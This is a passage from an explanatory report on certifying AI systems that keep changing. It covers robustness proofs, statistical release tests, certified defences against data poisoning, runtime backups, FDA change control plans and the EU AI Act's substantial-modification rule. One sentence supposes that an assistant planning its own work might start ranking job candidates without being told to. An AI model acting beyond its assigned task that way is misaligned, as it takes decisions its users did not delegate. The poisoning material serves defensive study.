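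The guarantee is modest even before an update. A change of size 1 could turn one colour value from 0 to 255, or alter 1,000 values by 8 each. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier was provably correct on 49% of images for changes up to 0.5, but on only 12% for changes up to 3. The extra noise needed to cover the larger changes also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. One reason is that this kind of smoothing covers only small additions to the input, so the certificate usually does not cover an image that an attacker has rotated.

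### How many trials a new version needs

Statistical tests of a failure rate become outdated in the same way. Suppose the issuer wants 95% confidence that its detector wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 genuine purchases. As with the simulated histories earlier, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure, here $0.999^n$, has to be 5% or less, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

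and the issuer needs 2,995 trials without a single failure. If each weekly update voids the earlier evidence, it needs 2,995 new ones every week, or about 156,000 a year.

Even then, the 95% applies to each version separately. For 95% confidence that all 52 versions meet the limit, the issuer can divide the 5% error allowance by 52, which raises the requirement to 6,944 trials a week. The trials also have to resemble the purchases the detector will screen and be independent of each other, so 50 purchases by one customer at one shop count as far fewer than 50 trials.

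Good detectors will often fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, the chance of 2,995 trials without a failure is 74%, and the chance of 6,944 is 50%. With the longer test, the issuer would reject half of its good updates, or need a still larger test that allows a few failures.

### When old evidence still counts

The issuer can reuse old evidence if it can show that the new version rarely disagrees with the old one. Any failure of the new version is either a case where the old version failed too or a case where the two disagree. If they disagree on at most a share $d$ of cases, then

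$$\text{new failure rate} \le \text{old failure rate} + d$$

The issuer can measure disagreement without labels by running both versions on the same purchases and counting the differences. Showing that $d$ is below 1 in 1,000 still takes 2,995 cases without a disagreement, but the issuer has millions of unlabelled purchases. However, the allowances add up. Ten updates that each add 0.1 percentage points raise the original limit by one percentage point.

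Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to smoothing in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*. They reuse the original model's certificates for a compressed version and estimate how often the two models disagree under the same noise. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) shows that if the winning share changes by at most $\zeta$, the radius is at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)$, provided that $p - \zeta$ is above one half. In the example above, a $\zeta$ of 0.02 would leave a radius of 0.94. Rare disagreements are easier to estimate precisely than a share near one half, so 10,000 noisy copies may be enough instead of 100,000. Ugare and colleagues certified compressed models up to 4.1 times as fast as from scratch. A retrained model may disagree with its predecessor much more often than a compressed one does, in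 which case the old certificates are of little use.

A useful update has to change some of the old model's decisions. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, therefore ask the developer to declare, before training, which inputs the update should affect. The operator then runs the old and new models on live traffic and counts changed decisions outside that region, which they call leakage. If the update causes no leakage, a sequential test like those used in monitoring can show that leakage is below 2% after 172 unlabelled cases. No valid test could show this with fewer than about 149 cases on average.

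Few ordinary updates would pass. The table shows three updates to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, measured on multiple-choice questions.

| Update | Decisions changed inside the declared region | Decisions changed outside it | Share of all changes that fell inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Legal questions | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Filing technology news under business | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |

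The medical update slightly raised accuracy outside its region, so an accuracy test would not have detected a problem. In the news update, the answer options always came in the same order during training, so the model learned to favor the letter C, which stood for business, and did the same on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options reduced the leakage to 7.9%.

Training the new model to match the old one's answers on a sample of unlabelled questions reduced leakage to a certifiable level. With this training, leakage could be shown to be below 5% after a few hundred to a few thousand cases, although one of the two main models lost part of a small medical gain as a result.

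Over a series of updates, the total change outside all the declared regions is at most the sum of the leakages from each update. At 5% a week, that limit reaches 100% after 20 weeks, so it no longer guarantees anything. If earlier audits influenced which model the operator kept, the operator needs fresh traffic for each audit or a much stricter test.

### Checking only what changed

A verifier can also prove the property again for the new version, using the old proof as a guide, instead of comparing the two versions. Verifiers usually work through a network layer by layer and calculate the range each signal can take. These ranges easily become too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each lie between −1 and 1. Their sum and their difference both lie between −2 and 2. A verifier that adds these two ranges concludes that the total lies between −4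 and 4, but the total is $2x_1$, which always lies between −2 and 2.

If the final range is too wide to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases. In many networks, each neuron passes on a positive signal and replaces a negative one with zero. The verifier picks a neuron whose signal could be positive or negative and analyzes each case separately, which narrows the ranges in both. It repeats this until it has proved the property in every case or found a counterexample. With $n$ undecided neurons there may be up to $2^n$ cases, so a full proof can take an extremely long time.

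*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a verifier that saves the tree of cases from the first proof. In the paper's worked example, the original proof takes nine range calculations. For the updated network, the verifier goes straight to the final cases and needs five calculations, or three after removing splits that had helped little. The method was 2.4 times as fast as starting again on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

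The verifier recalculates every range with the new weights, so the result is a complete proof about the new network. But the developer doesn't know beforehand whether the proof will succeed, and at these speeds a verification that would take 24 hours from scratch still takes 6 to 10. The new network must also have the same architecture as the old one, and the speedup shrinks as the weights change more.

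Later methods reuse other parts of a proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) records conflicts found while verifying the original network and uses them to rule out cases for a compressed one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also reuses conflicts, but across a series of questions about an unchanged network.

Reusing proofs doesn't always save time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that store a proven region of signals partway through a network. If a new question's signals fall inside this region, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. With a region stored halfway through and half of the questions matching, this saves at most a quarter of the work, not counting the extra work of creating and searching the stored regions. In some cases reuse made verification slower. The group's own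 tool, which decides where to store regions and when to do without them, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method. These savings are for a fixed network, and an update to the later layers would void the stored proofs as well.

### Keeping updates inside a proven region

A developer can also do the proof first and then restrict updates to those it covers. Suppose a detector multiplies one feature of a purchase by a weight and raises an alert if the score is at least 50. If the feature is 10 and the weight is 6, the score is 60. The same purchase will still trigger an alert after any update that keeps the weight at 5 or above, whatever data or training method produced it.

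*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a whole network. The method looks for a large box of weight settings, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each weight, in which every setting provably meets a requirement on the old task. If an update would take a weight past one of its limits, the method sets the weight to that limit. The guarantee therefore holds even if an attacker chose the training data.

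The proof uses a finite sample of the old task, so it needs a margin. For an accuracy requirement and $N$ independent held-out cases, the margin at 95% confidence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.9 points. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the developer has to show that even the worst setting in the box gets at least 93.9% on the sample.

Checking a box takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally, but finding a good box is harder. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so in a deep network the method may permit almost no change to the early layers. In an experiment with photographs, the group trained the whole network on the first task and then updated only its last layer. Each further task the model must remember adds its own box, and later updates have to stay inside all of them.

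A more basic limitation is that the guarantee covers only the old data. In the release test's notation, it sets a lower bound on $A(z_t, D_0)$, but the issuer cares about $A(z_t, D_t)$. Under concept drift, as when small supermarket purchases stop being harmless, a box that preserves the old answers would block the update the issuer needs. The method is better suited to requirements that should never change, such as refusing certain requests, than to tasks whose correct answers change.

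### Limiting what poisoned examples can do

The methods so far restrict the model or compare its versions. A developer can instead design the training procedure so that the effect of the gradual poisoning attacks described earlier is provably limited. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the example, trains a separate classifier on each group, and combines their predictions by voting.

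Each poisoned example ends up in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 classifiers vote on a purchase, and 70 call it fraud while 30 call it genuine. If 19 of the 70 switch sides, fraud still wins 51 to 49. The decision provably withstands any 19 poisoned examples, however the gang designs them. The developer gets a new certificate with every retraining because the argument depends on the procedure, not on particular weights.

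The drawback is that each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data. To withstand $r$ poisoned examples, the method needs more than $2r$ groups even if the vote is unanimous. In the earlier example, a gang had to make 10,000 undisputed purchases a week to get its thefts through. Proving that the detector can withstand that many would take more than 20,000 groups. With 2 million transactions a week and a fraud rate of 0.2%, the average group would contain about 100 transactions and 0.2 frauds, which is far too few to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could protect at least half of the test images against nine inserted images.

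Stronger guarantees are possible if the attacker can only change labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the smoothing argument to the training labels instead of the input.

For systems that keep retraining, *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes a guarantee against attacks of limited duration. Suppose 25 classifiers vote, each trained on a different week. An attack that lasts eight weeks can control at most eight votes, whether the attackers make ten purchases or a million. Any decision with a margin of more than 16 votes is safe. But the detector also learns new types of fraud slowly, because many weekly classifiers must learn to recognize one before the vote changes.

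These proofs assume that a poisoned example affects only its own group. The issuer's detector violates this assumption because a poisoned example this week can change which cards investigators label next week, and so change the data in every group. The certificate is valid for one training run on a given data set, but the issuer would need a further argument to cover the whole loop of labeling and retraining.

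### A verified backup

Runtime assurance leaves the learning system unverified and adds three simpler parts: a monitor, a backup controller and a switch between the learning system and the backup. Engineers prove that the backup can keep the overall system within its limits if the monitor triggers the switch in time.

Suppose a self-driving vehicle approaches a wall at 20 metres per second. Its backup needs half a second to take over and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle travels 10 metres before the brakes come on and another $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres while braking. If the monitor always hands control to the backup with more than 50 metres left, the vehicle stops before the wall, whatever the learned controller outputs. The proof doesn't use the learned controller's weights, so engineers can update the controller every night without redoing the proof.

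A change in the outside world can still break the guarantee. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 90 metres to stop, so a switch to the backup at 50 metres is too late. A large safety margin helps, but it makes the backup take over unnecessarily more often. A bad update also makes the backup take over more often, so the vehicle remains safe but keeps stopping. Operators should therefore track how often the backup takes over.

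NASA used a similar arrangement in the 2000s, when its Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a learning neural network in a modified F-15 fighter. The network adjusted the controls during flight so that the pilot could still handle the aircraft after damage or a failure. Engineers could not test every state the network might reach through learning, so they limited its influence on the controls and kept the conventional control system ready to take over.

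Bosworth and Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 on flights in which the software simulated a jammed stabilator, a movable tail surface. With the network learning, the aircraft's response in pitch (nose up or down) generally improved, but in roll the pilot tended to over-correct and cause an oscillation. The backup could keep such a problem under control, but no proof about the backup could show that the learning helped. NASA had approved an experiment with trained test pilots, and certifying a learning controller for passenger aircraft would require meeting a much higher standard.

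Runtime assurance works best when there is a measurable limit and a safe action that is always available. Braking in front of a wall meets both conditions. A card issuer could cap unconfirmed spending at €500 per card per day, which would limit the daily loss on a stolen card to that amount even if the fraud detector approved everything. But the cap can't prove that any single decision is right, because nobody can measure how close a purchase is to being fraud.

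### The largest networks in verification

The annual neural network verification competition gives a good picture of what provers can handle. The largest network in both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Provers must determine whether small changes to between one and all 150,528 of its input values can alter the label.

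Other problems involve checking whether a collision-avoidance network gives the right turning advice throughout a range of flight positions, or whether a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part responds in the right direction as its inputs change. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two people built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

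The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One set of problems has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, but the organisers of another set had to shrink its vision transformers, relatives of the networks in language models, to fewer than 80,000 parameters. Verifiers also run out of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights between two graphics processors to reduce the load on each, and completed a proof for an image classifier from the competition. The competition's networks of that type have at most 3.8 million parameters.

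A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one case for the winner. They hope to eventually require proofs that other programs can check. For now, the Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI treats formal methods as a complement to physical tests, which seems right.

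### Why "safe behaviour" is hard to state

The largest language model that Usama and Qadir audited has 72 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as VGG-16. But even a much faster verifier would need a precise property to prove, meaning a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet.

For an image, a guarantee can cover all pictures within a small distance of a given one. Sentences have no such neighbourhood, because similar wording can hide different meanings and different wording can carry the same one. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, while two requests for the same dangerous recipe may have no words in common. The competition's sentence problems instead use a language model to turn each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers, then draw a box around them. The verifier proves that a small classifier gives every point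 in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, so a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

The condition on the outputs is harder still. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as avoiding a set of harmful answers. Nobody can list that set, so the paper uses an oracle to decide which answers are harmful. The oracle may be a list of banned words, another neural network or a human moderator, and any certificate is only as reliable as the oracle. The paper also assumes that once an answer has become harmful, no continuation can make it harmless. This fails for an answer that begins "Bleach cures the flu" and continues "is a dangerous myth".

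Their bounds apply to one prompt and one set of weights. If $n$ sampled answers are all harmless, the upper limit on the chance of a harmful one, at confidence $1-\alpha$, is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

If a model gives 1,000 harmless answers to a prompt, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.53%, at 99% confidence. If a million people sent that prompt, up to 5,300 of them could still get a harmful answer. The result also depends on the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at a setting of 0.7 and four at 1.0, with the same prompt and weights, so an operator could void the certificate by changing that setting alone.

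Proving that an update left behaviour unchanged avoids the need to define harm, but it requires a definition of "unchanged". For multiple-choice questions, Usama and Qadir can compare the chosen letters. In open-ended chat, they found that grouping the requests differently, without any update, changed the substance of 11% to 21% of a model's responses, because tiny rounding differences can lead to different words. In chat, they could not certify any of the updates they tested.

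## How do certifiers and regulators approve systems that will change?

Regulators mostly approve machine learning systems on the basis of tests and documents, because a proof can rarely cover a useful update to a large model. They also have to decide whether an approval still holds after the system changes. Aviation authorities approve one frozen version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get a range of changes approved in advance. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the original assessment covered the change.

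### Frozen software in aircraft

An aviation authority certifies a type of aircraft using evidence about one exactly specified design, which every aircraft of that type has to match. If the software learned in flight, an airline with 200 aircraft would soon have 200 different versions of it, none of them tested. After an accident, investigators would also have to work out what that particular aircraft's software had learned.

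The March 2024 issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in flight. SAE International and EUROCAE, the industry bodies behind a joint process standard for AI in aircraft, also began with models trained offline. Manufacturers have no agreed way to show that learning in flight is safe, although these limits aren't a permanent ban. They can still collect data from flights, retrain the model on the ground and submit the result as a design change.

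*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, leaves aviation under its own authorities. But when the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including one on systems that keep learning.

Freezing works well when the world stays much the same. The laws of aerodynamics don't change, so a frozen flight controller can remain accurate for decades. Freezing is riskier in a market such as housing, where prices change. The property company Zillow used an algorithm to value the homes it bought. According to Brecker and colleagues, Zillow didn't adjust the algorithm to changing market conditions, so it overestimated what the houses were worth. Zillow noticed late, lost $304 million and closed its home-buying business in November 2021.

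Many organisations freeze their systems even though no regulator requires it. Experts interviewed by Brecker's group said that fear of undesirable changes was one of the main reasons organisations typically don't retrain. Not retraining avoids the risk of a bad update, but the system's performance may then degrade without anyone noticing.

### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer that wants to change an authorised medical device generally has to file a new submission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed an alternative for machine learning in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The manufacturer can include a change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The current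 guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

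### A worked example

Fibresolve is a program that examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under the plan. The device's developers wrote the paper, so it is not an independent evaluation.

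Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath), and combines the two networks' outputs. If the lung measurement is missing, the program uses version 1, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients.

The protocol required version 2 to meet the original device's targets, which included detecting more than 30% of the patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 80% of the others. Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, after allowing for chance. The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients from the original study, none of whom was in the training data.

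| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients whom it correctly cleared (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients and, judging by the figures, version 2 was right about eight of them. This is reasonable evidence that the update did no harm, but the improvement could be due to chance. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lungs still worked well.

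Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients can't affect it. But the cases date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison estimates the effect of the update on old data, which is $A(z_1, D_0) - A(z_0, D_0)$ in the notation of the release test. It doesn't measure how either version performs on current scanners and patients, so the manufacturer also needs monitoring.

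The protocol's fixed targets become more important over a series of updates. With a sample of this size, a version that detected four fewer of the 83 patients could still pass the 10-point comparison. If three updates in a row did that, the number detected would fall from 34 to 22, or 27% of the patients, and the third update would fail the requirement to exceed 30%. Tahamtani-Omran's group describes the comparison as being with the "prior version" in one place and the "originally authorized version" in another. These are the same for version 2 but not for version 3, and only a comparison with the original would reveal the total loss.

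Picking the best of several candidates for version 3 on the same 300 patients would make version 3's score too high, as with the card issuer's 20 candidate updates. A plan that covers many updates should therefore provide for new test patients.

### How many devices have a plan?

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They consider this a missed opportunity and don't know what is holding manufacturers back, since companies with little experience also obtained plans.

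The public records of predetermined change control plans are often incomplete. About 90% included a list of modifications, 83% a test protocol and 72% an impact assessment. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on principles for such plans, explains that the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each change must reach. Without this summary, a hospital can't tell how much next month's version may differ from this month's.

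The count doesn't separate devices that learn in use from locked devices that their makers update occasionally. Fibresolve is locked, and its developers made one planned change rather than retraining freely. The FDA's guidance does allow for changes that software makes automatically, so a plan could in principle cover a device that learns. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. If a device updated itself after every patient, the plan would need to specify an automatic test that could block a bad update before the next patient arrived. That test would need correct diagnoses, which often take months to establish.

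### When a plan is too broad

The value of a plan depends on how precisely it limits the changes. Suppose a plan allows any retraining that keeps a cancer detector's overall sensitivity at 45% or more. An update could meet that minimum by finding more of the common cancers while missing all the rare ones, as in a false recovery. The regulator could prevent this by requiring a separate minimum for each type of cancer.

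But a narrow plan covers only the changes its writers anticipated. A plan written in early 2019 for retraining a lung-scan program on more patients with known diseases would not have allowed the manufacturer to add Covid-19 a year later. In a fast-changing field, the most valuable updates may still need a new submission.

The EU's AI Act allows a provider to plan changes in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. The EU's separate medical device law has no directly equivalent concept, so a manufacturer can't assume that a change that needs no new assessment under one law needs none under the other.

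### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices, and others have listed uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The Act expressly leaves fraud detection out of the credit category, so a lender's credit-scoring model is high-risk but the card issuer's fraud detector isn't.

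Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. A later change is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes over the provider's duties.

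Under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A provider can therefore choose between a broad assessment that takes more work at the start and a narrow one that it may have to repeat often. For a repeat assessment, the Commission's general guide to product rules allows a manufacturer to reuse tests of anything the modification did not affect.

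Article 15 of the Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, suppose a hiring tool learns from the performance of people the company hired, and the company hires only people the tool shortlisted. The tool then never gets evidence about the applicants it wrongly rejected. The company could reduce this problem by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tool ranked low. The fraud detector has the same problem with cards that investigators never check.

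Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check whether the system still complies. This partly fills a gap in the modification rule, which applies only when the system changes and so doesn't cover an unchanged system that has become outdated. The 2026 amendments replaced the planned compulsory template for this monitoring with a voluntary one, which the Commission must include in guidance it publishes by 2 September 2027.

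### Hard cases

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

| Change | Against calling it substantial | For calling it substantial |
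|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for all jobs, not just entry-level ones | The software and the data stay the same | It affects more people and ranks them for different work |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | The data are of the same kind | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| Adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist | The vendor provides these settings | Different people make the shortlist |
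| Replacing the underlying language model | The purpose stays the same | Accuracy changes significantly |

How certifiers and regulators approve a system that will change depends mainly on what the original assessment covered. Schnurr recommends that the EU's AI Office publish criteria and lists of examples, as regulators have done for software in medical devices.

Another of his examples shows how an approved change to one system can harm another system that hasn't changed. A hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's surgical risk and another to watch for deterioration after surgery. The second program uses the first one's risk rating to set its alarm's sensitivity. The first vendor recalibrates its program under an approved plan, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the ratings no longer mean what they did when the second vendor tested the alarm, so the alarm may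 become less reliable. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, and it is unclear who is responsible for the combination.

General-purpose assistants are harder still, because they have no original assessment for a specific purpose to compare later uses with. Recruiters may first ask an assistant to summarise CVs, then gradually rely on it to compare candidates. An assistant that plans its own work might begin ranking candidates without being told to. Schnurr thinks the Act's rule on changes of purpose suits deliberate decisions but not purposes that emerge this way.

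The Act also complicates the testing of updates. It exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. If a provider shows an updated hiring tool to a random tenth of its customers, an authority might treat this as research or as use of a modified system. The Act's regulated route for testing high-risk systems on real people requires a test plan, registration and informed consent. A provider could instead run the new version on the same applications without showing or using its answers, but then it wouldn't learn how recruiters respond to them.

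### Dates and standards

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In May 2026, the EU's institutions provisionally agreed to delay them. They adopted the delay on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU said it delayed them mainly because technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late.

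A high-risk system that is already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason not to update their systems. A vendor with an ageing hiring tool may put off an update that would make it more accurate, because the update could trigger the full set of duties. If the tool retrains itself every week, the vendor can't show that the changes were determined in an original assessment, because there wasn't one.

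A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gains this status after the Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The first for high-risk AI, EN 18286 on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

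A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work and doesn't set how accurate or robust its system must be. A 2026 overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as under development. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date for the first part of the trustworthiness standard, which would leave providers about six months before the first duties apply. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write these standards, have tried to save time by skipping the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation goes well, leaving any comments from that consultation for the next edition.

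### Many small changes

A rule that applies only to significant changes can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 40% of men and 38% of women when the provider assesses it. The provider treats a shift of more than two points from the previous version as substantial. Each monthly retraining lowers the rate for women by only half a point, so no update reaches the limit, but after a year the tool shortlists 32% of women and still 40% of men.

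Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. He says regulators should weigh these checks against their cost to companies. Otherwise, he wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping that cost low.

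A fixed baseline, as in monitoring, is a safeguard that takes less work. The provider compares every new version with both its predecessor and the version it originally assessed. In the example, the total shift would pass two points at the fifth update. The provider should run the original and new versions on the same current applications, because the shortlisting rate can also change when different people apply. The Act's definition refers to the initial assessment, so an authority could reasonably measure changes from that point, although the Act has no explicit rule that small changes add up.

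### How long should an assessment last?

Brecker's group sorts the causes of change into accidents, updates and design. Accidents include hidden flaws in the data, new hardware and changes in the outside world. Updates are occasional and deliberate, while a system that changes by design keeps learning. Requiring new approval after a significant change works best for updates, because whoever makes them knows when they happen. An expiry date on an approval forces a new assessment even when nobody has noticed a change.

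The right period depends on how often the world changes. Suppose that changes serious enough to invalidate an assessment happen at random, on average $\lambda$ times a year, and that the provider reassesses the system every $T$ years and fixes whatever it finds. The share of the time during which the system is in use with an invalid assessment is

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

For one such change every three years on average, this gives:

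| Time between assessments | Share of the time with an invalid assessment |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 37% |
| 1 year | 15% |
| 3 months | 4% |

Frequent reassessment helps a lot, but it is expensive and can't reduce the figure to zero. Instacart's model lost a third of its accuracy in a month, so even a quarterly assessment could have missed the drop for weeks. Brecker and colleagues add that when a system learns continuously, there may not be enough time between learning cycles to find out what has changed. Their interviewees said that tools for continuous reassessment were beginning to appear, but that some were too expensive for the systems they were meant to check, and that the tools detected deviations only after they had happened.

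New assessments can also leave out the same cases as old ones. One of the group's interviewees described a healthcare system that counted people's steps to detect certain illnesses. It did well in testing, but later gave poor results for a person with a rare illness that affected how they walked. At first, the developers blamed the step-counting device. The system would have passed an annual test every year if the test had used the same kinds of patients as before. One consultant answered "we hope and pray" when asked how anyone could know that a system would stay sound.

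Brecker's group recommends that assessors list the outside changes they expect, where those changes might come from and what harm they could do, and then keep watching for them. An assessor could turn this list into conditions on the certificate. For example, a credit model's certificate might run for a year but lapse early if interest rates rise by more than two points, if the lender enters a new market, or if defaults exceed the predicted level by a set margin. The lender would then have a clear reason to seek a new assessment early, at least for foreseen changes.

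## Should resilience testing be required for AI systems?

An assessor can make a credit model's certificate lapse when interest rates jump, but only if the lender needs a certificate in the first place. Outside regulated industries, operators mostly decide for themselves whether to test how their AI systems cope with attacks, faults and change. A law could require an operator such as the card issuer to do any of four things:

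- run a test, such as a simulated poisoning attack on the fraud detector every year, whatever the result
- pass the test, for example by still catching 35 frauds a day while a gang controls 0.5% of the purchases labelled genuine
- monitor the detector in use and report serious failures to a supervisor
- show that it can keep card payments going without the detector

An issuer can meet one of these duties and fail another. It has met the duty to test even if its catch drops to 10 in the simulated attack, and good fallback rules can keep payments going even if nobody has ever tested the detector.

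Each duty already binds somebody:

| Duty | Who already has it |
|---|---|
| Run a test | Financial firms in the EU, for their computer systems in general |
| Pass a test | Medical device makers that update under an FDA change control plan and, from December 2027, providers of high-risk AI in the EU |
| Monitor and report | Financial firms in the EU, for major computer incidents |
| Continue without the system | Financial firms in the UK, for important services, and in the EU, for critical functions |

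The financial rules already apply to a card issuer's fraud detector, because they cover software of every kind.

### How far the financial rules reach

DORA, the EU law that requires some banks to hire testers to attack their live systems, has no separate regime for AI. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), non-binding guidance from Germany's financial supervisor, classifies an AI system as a network and information system and the model inside it as software. A German card issuer therefore has to test whether a new fraud detector suits its purpose, and has to rehearse its continuity plans at least once a year. If a cloud supplier runs a detector that supports a critical function, the issuer also needs a plan for leaving that supplier without interrupting the service.

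The guidance is much less useful on learning. BaFin expressly leaves out adaptiveness, along with a model's mathematical method, data and validation. It suggests simulated poisoning attacks and stress tests with heavily shifted data, but doesn't require them. It does list retraining as an example of a change to an AI system, and changes typically go through an independent review, documented tests and preparation of a fallback. For an issuer that retrains weekly, this is practical only if it automates most of the checks. A detector that learns from every case changes continuously, so it has no separate changes to review.

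Guidance can matter even if it isn't binding. *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, from the law firm Jones Day, tells readers to expect closer scrutiny from supervisors and to reassess how they test AI.

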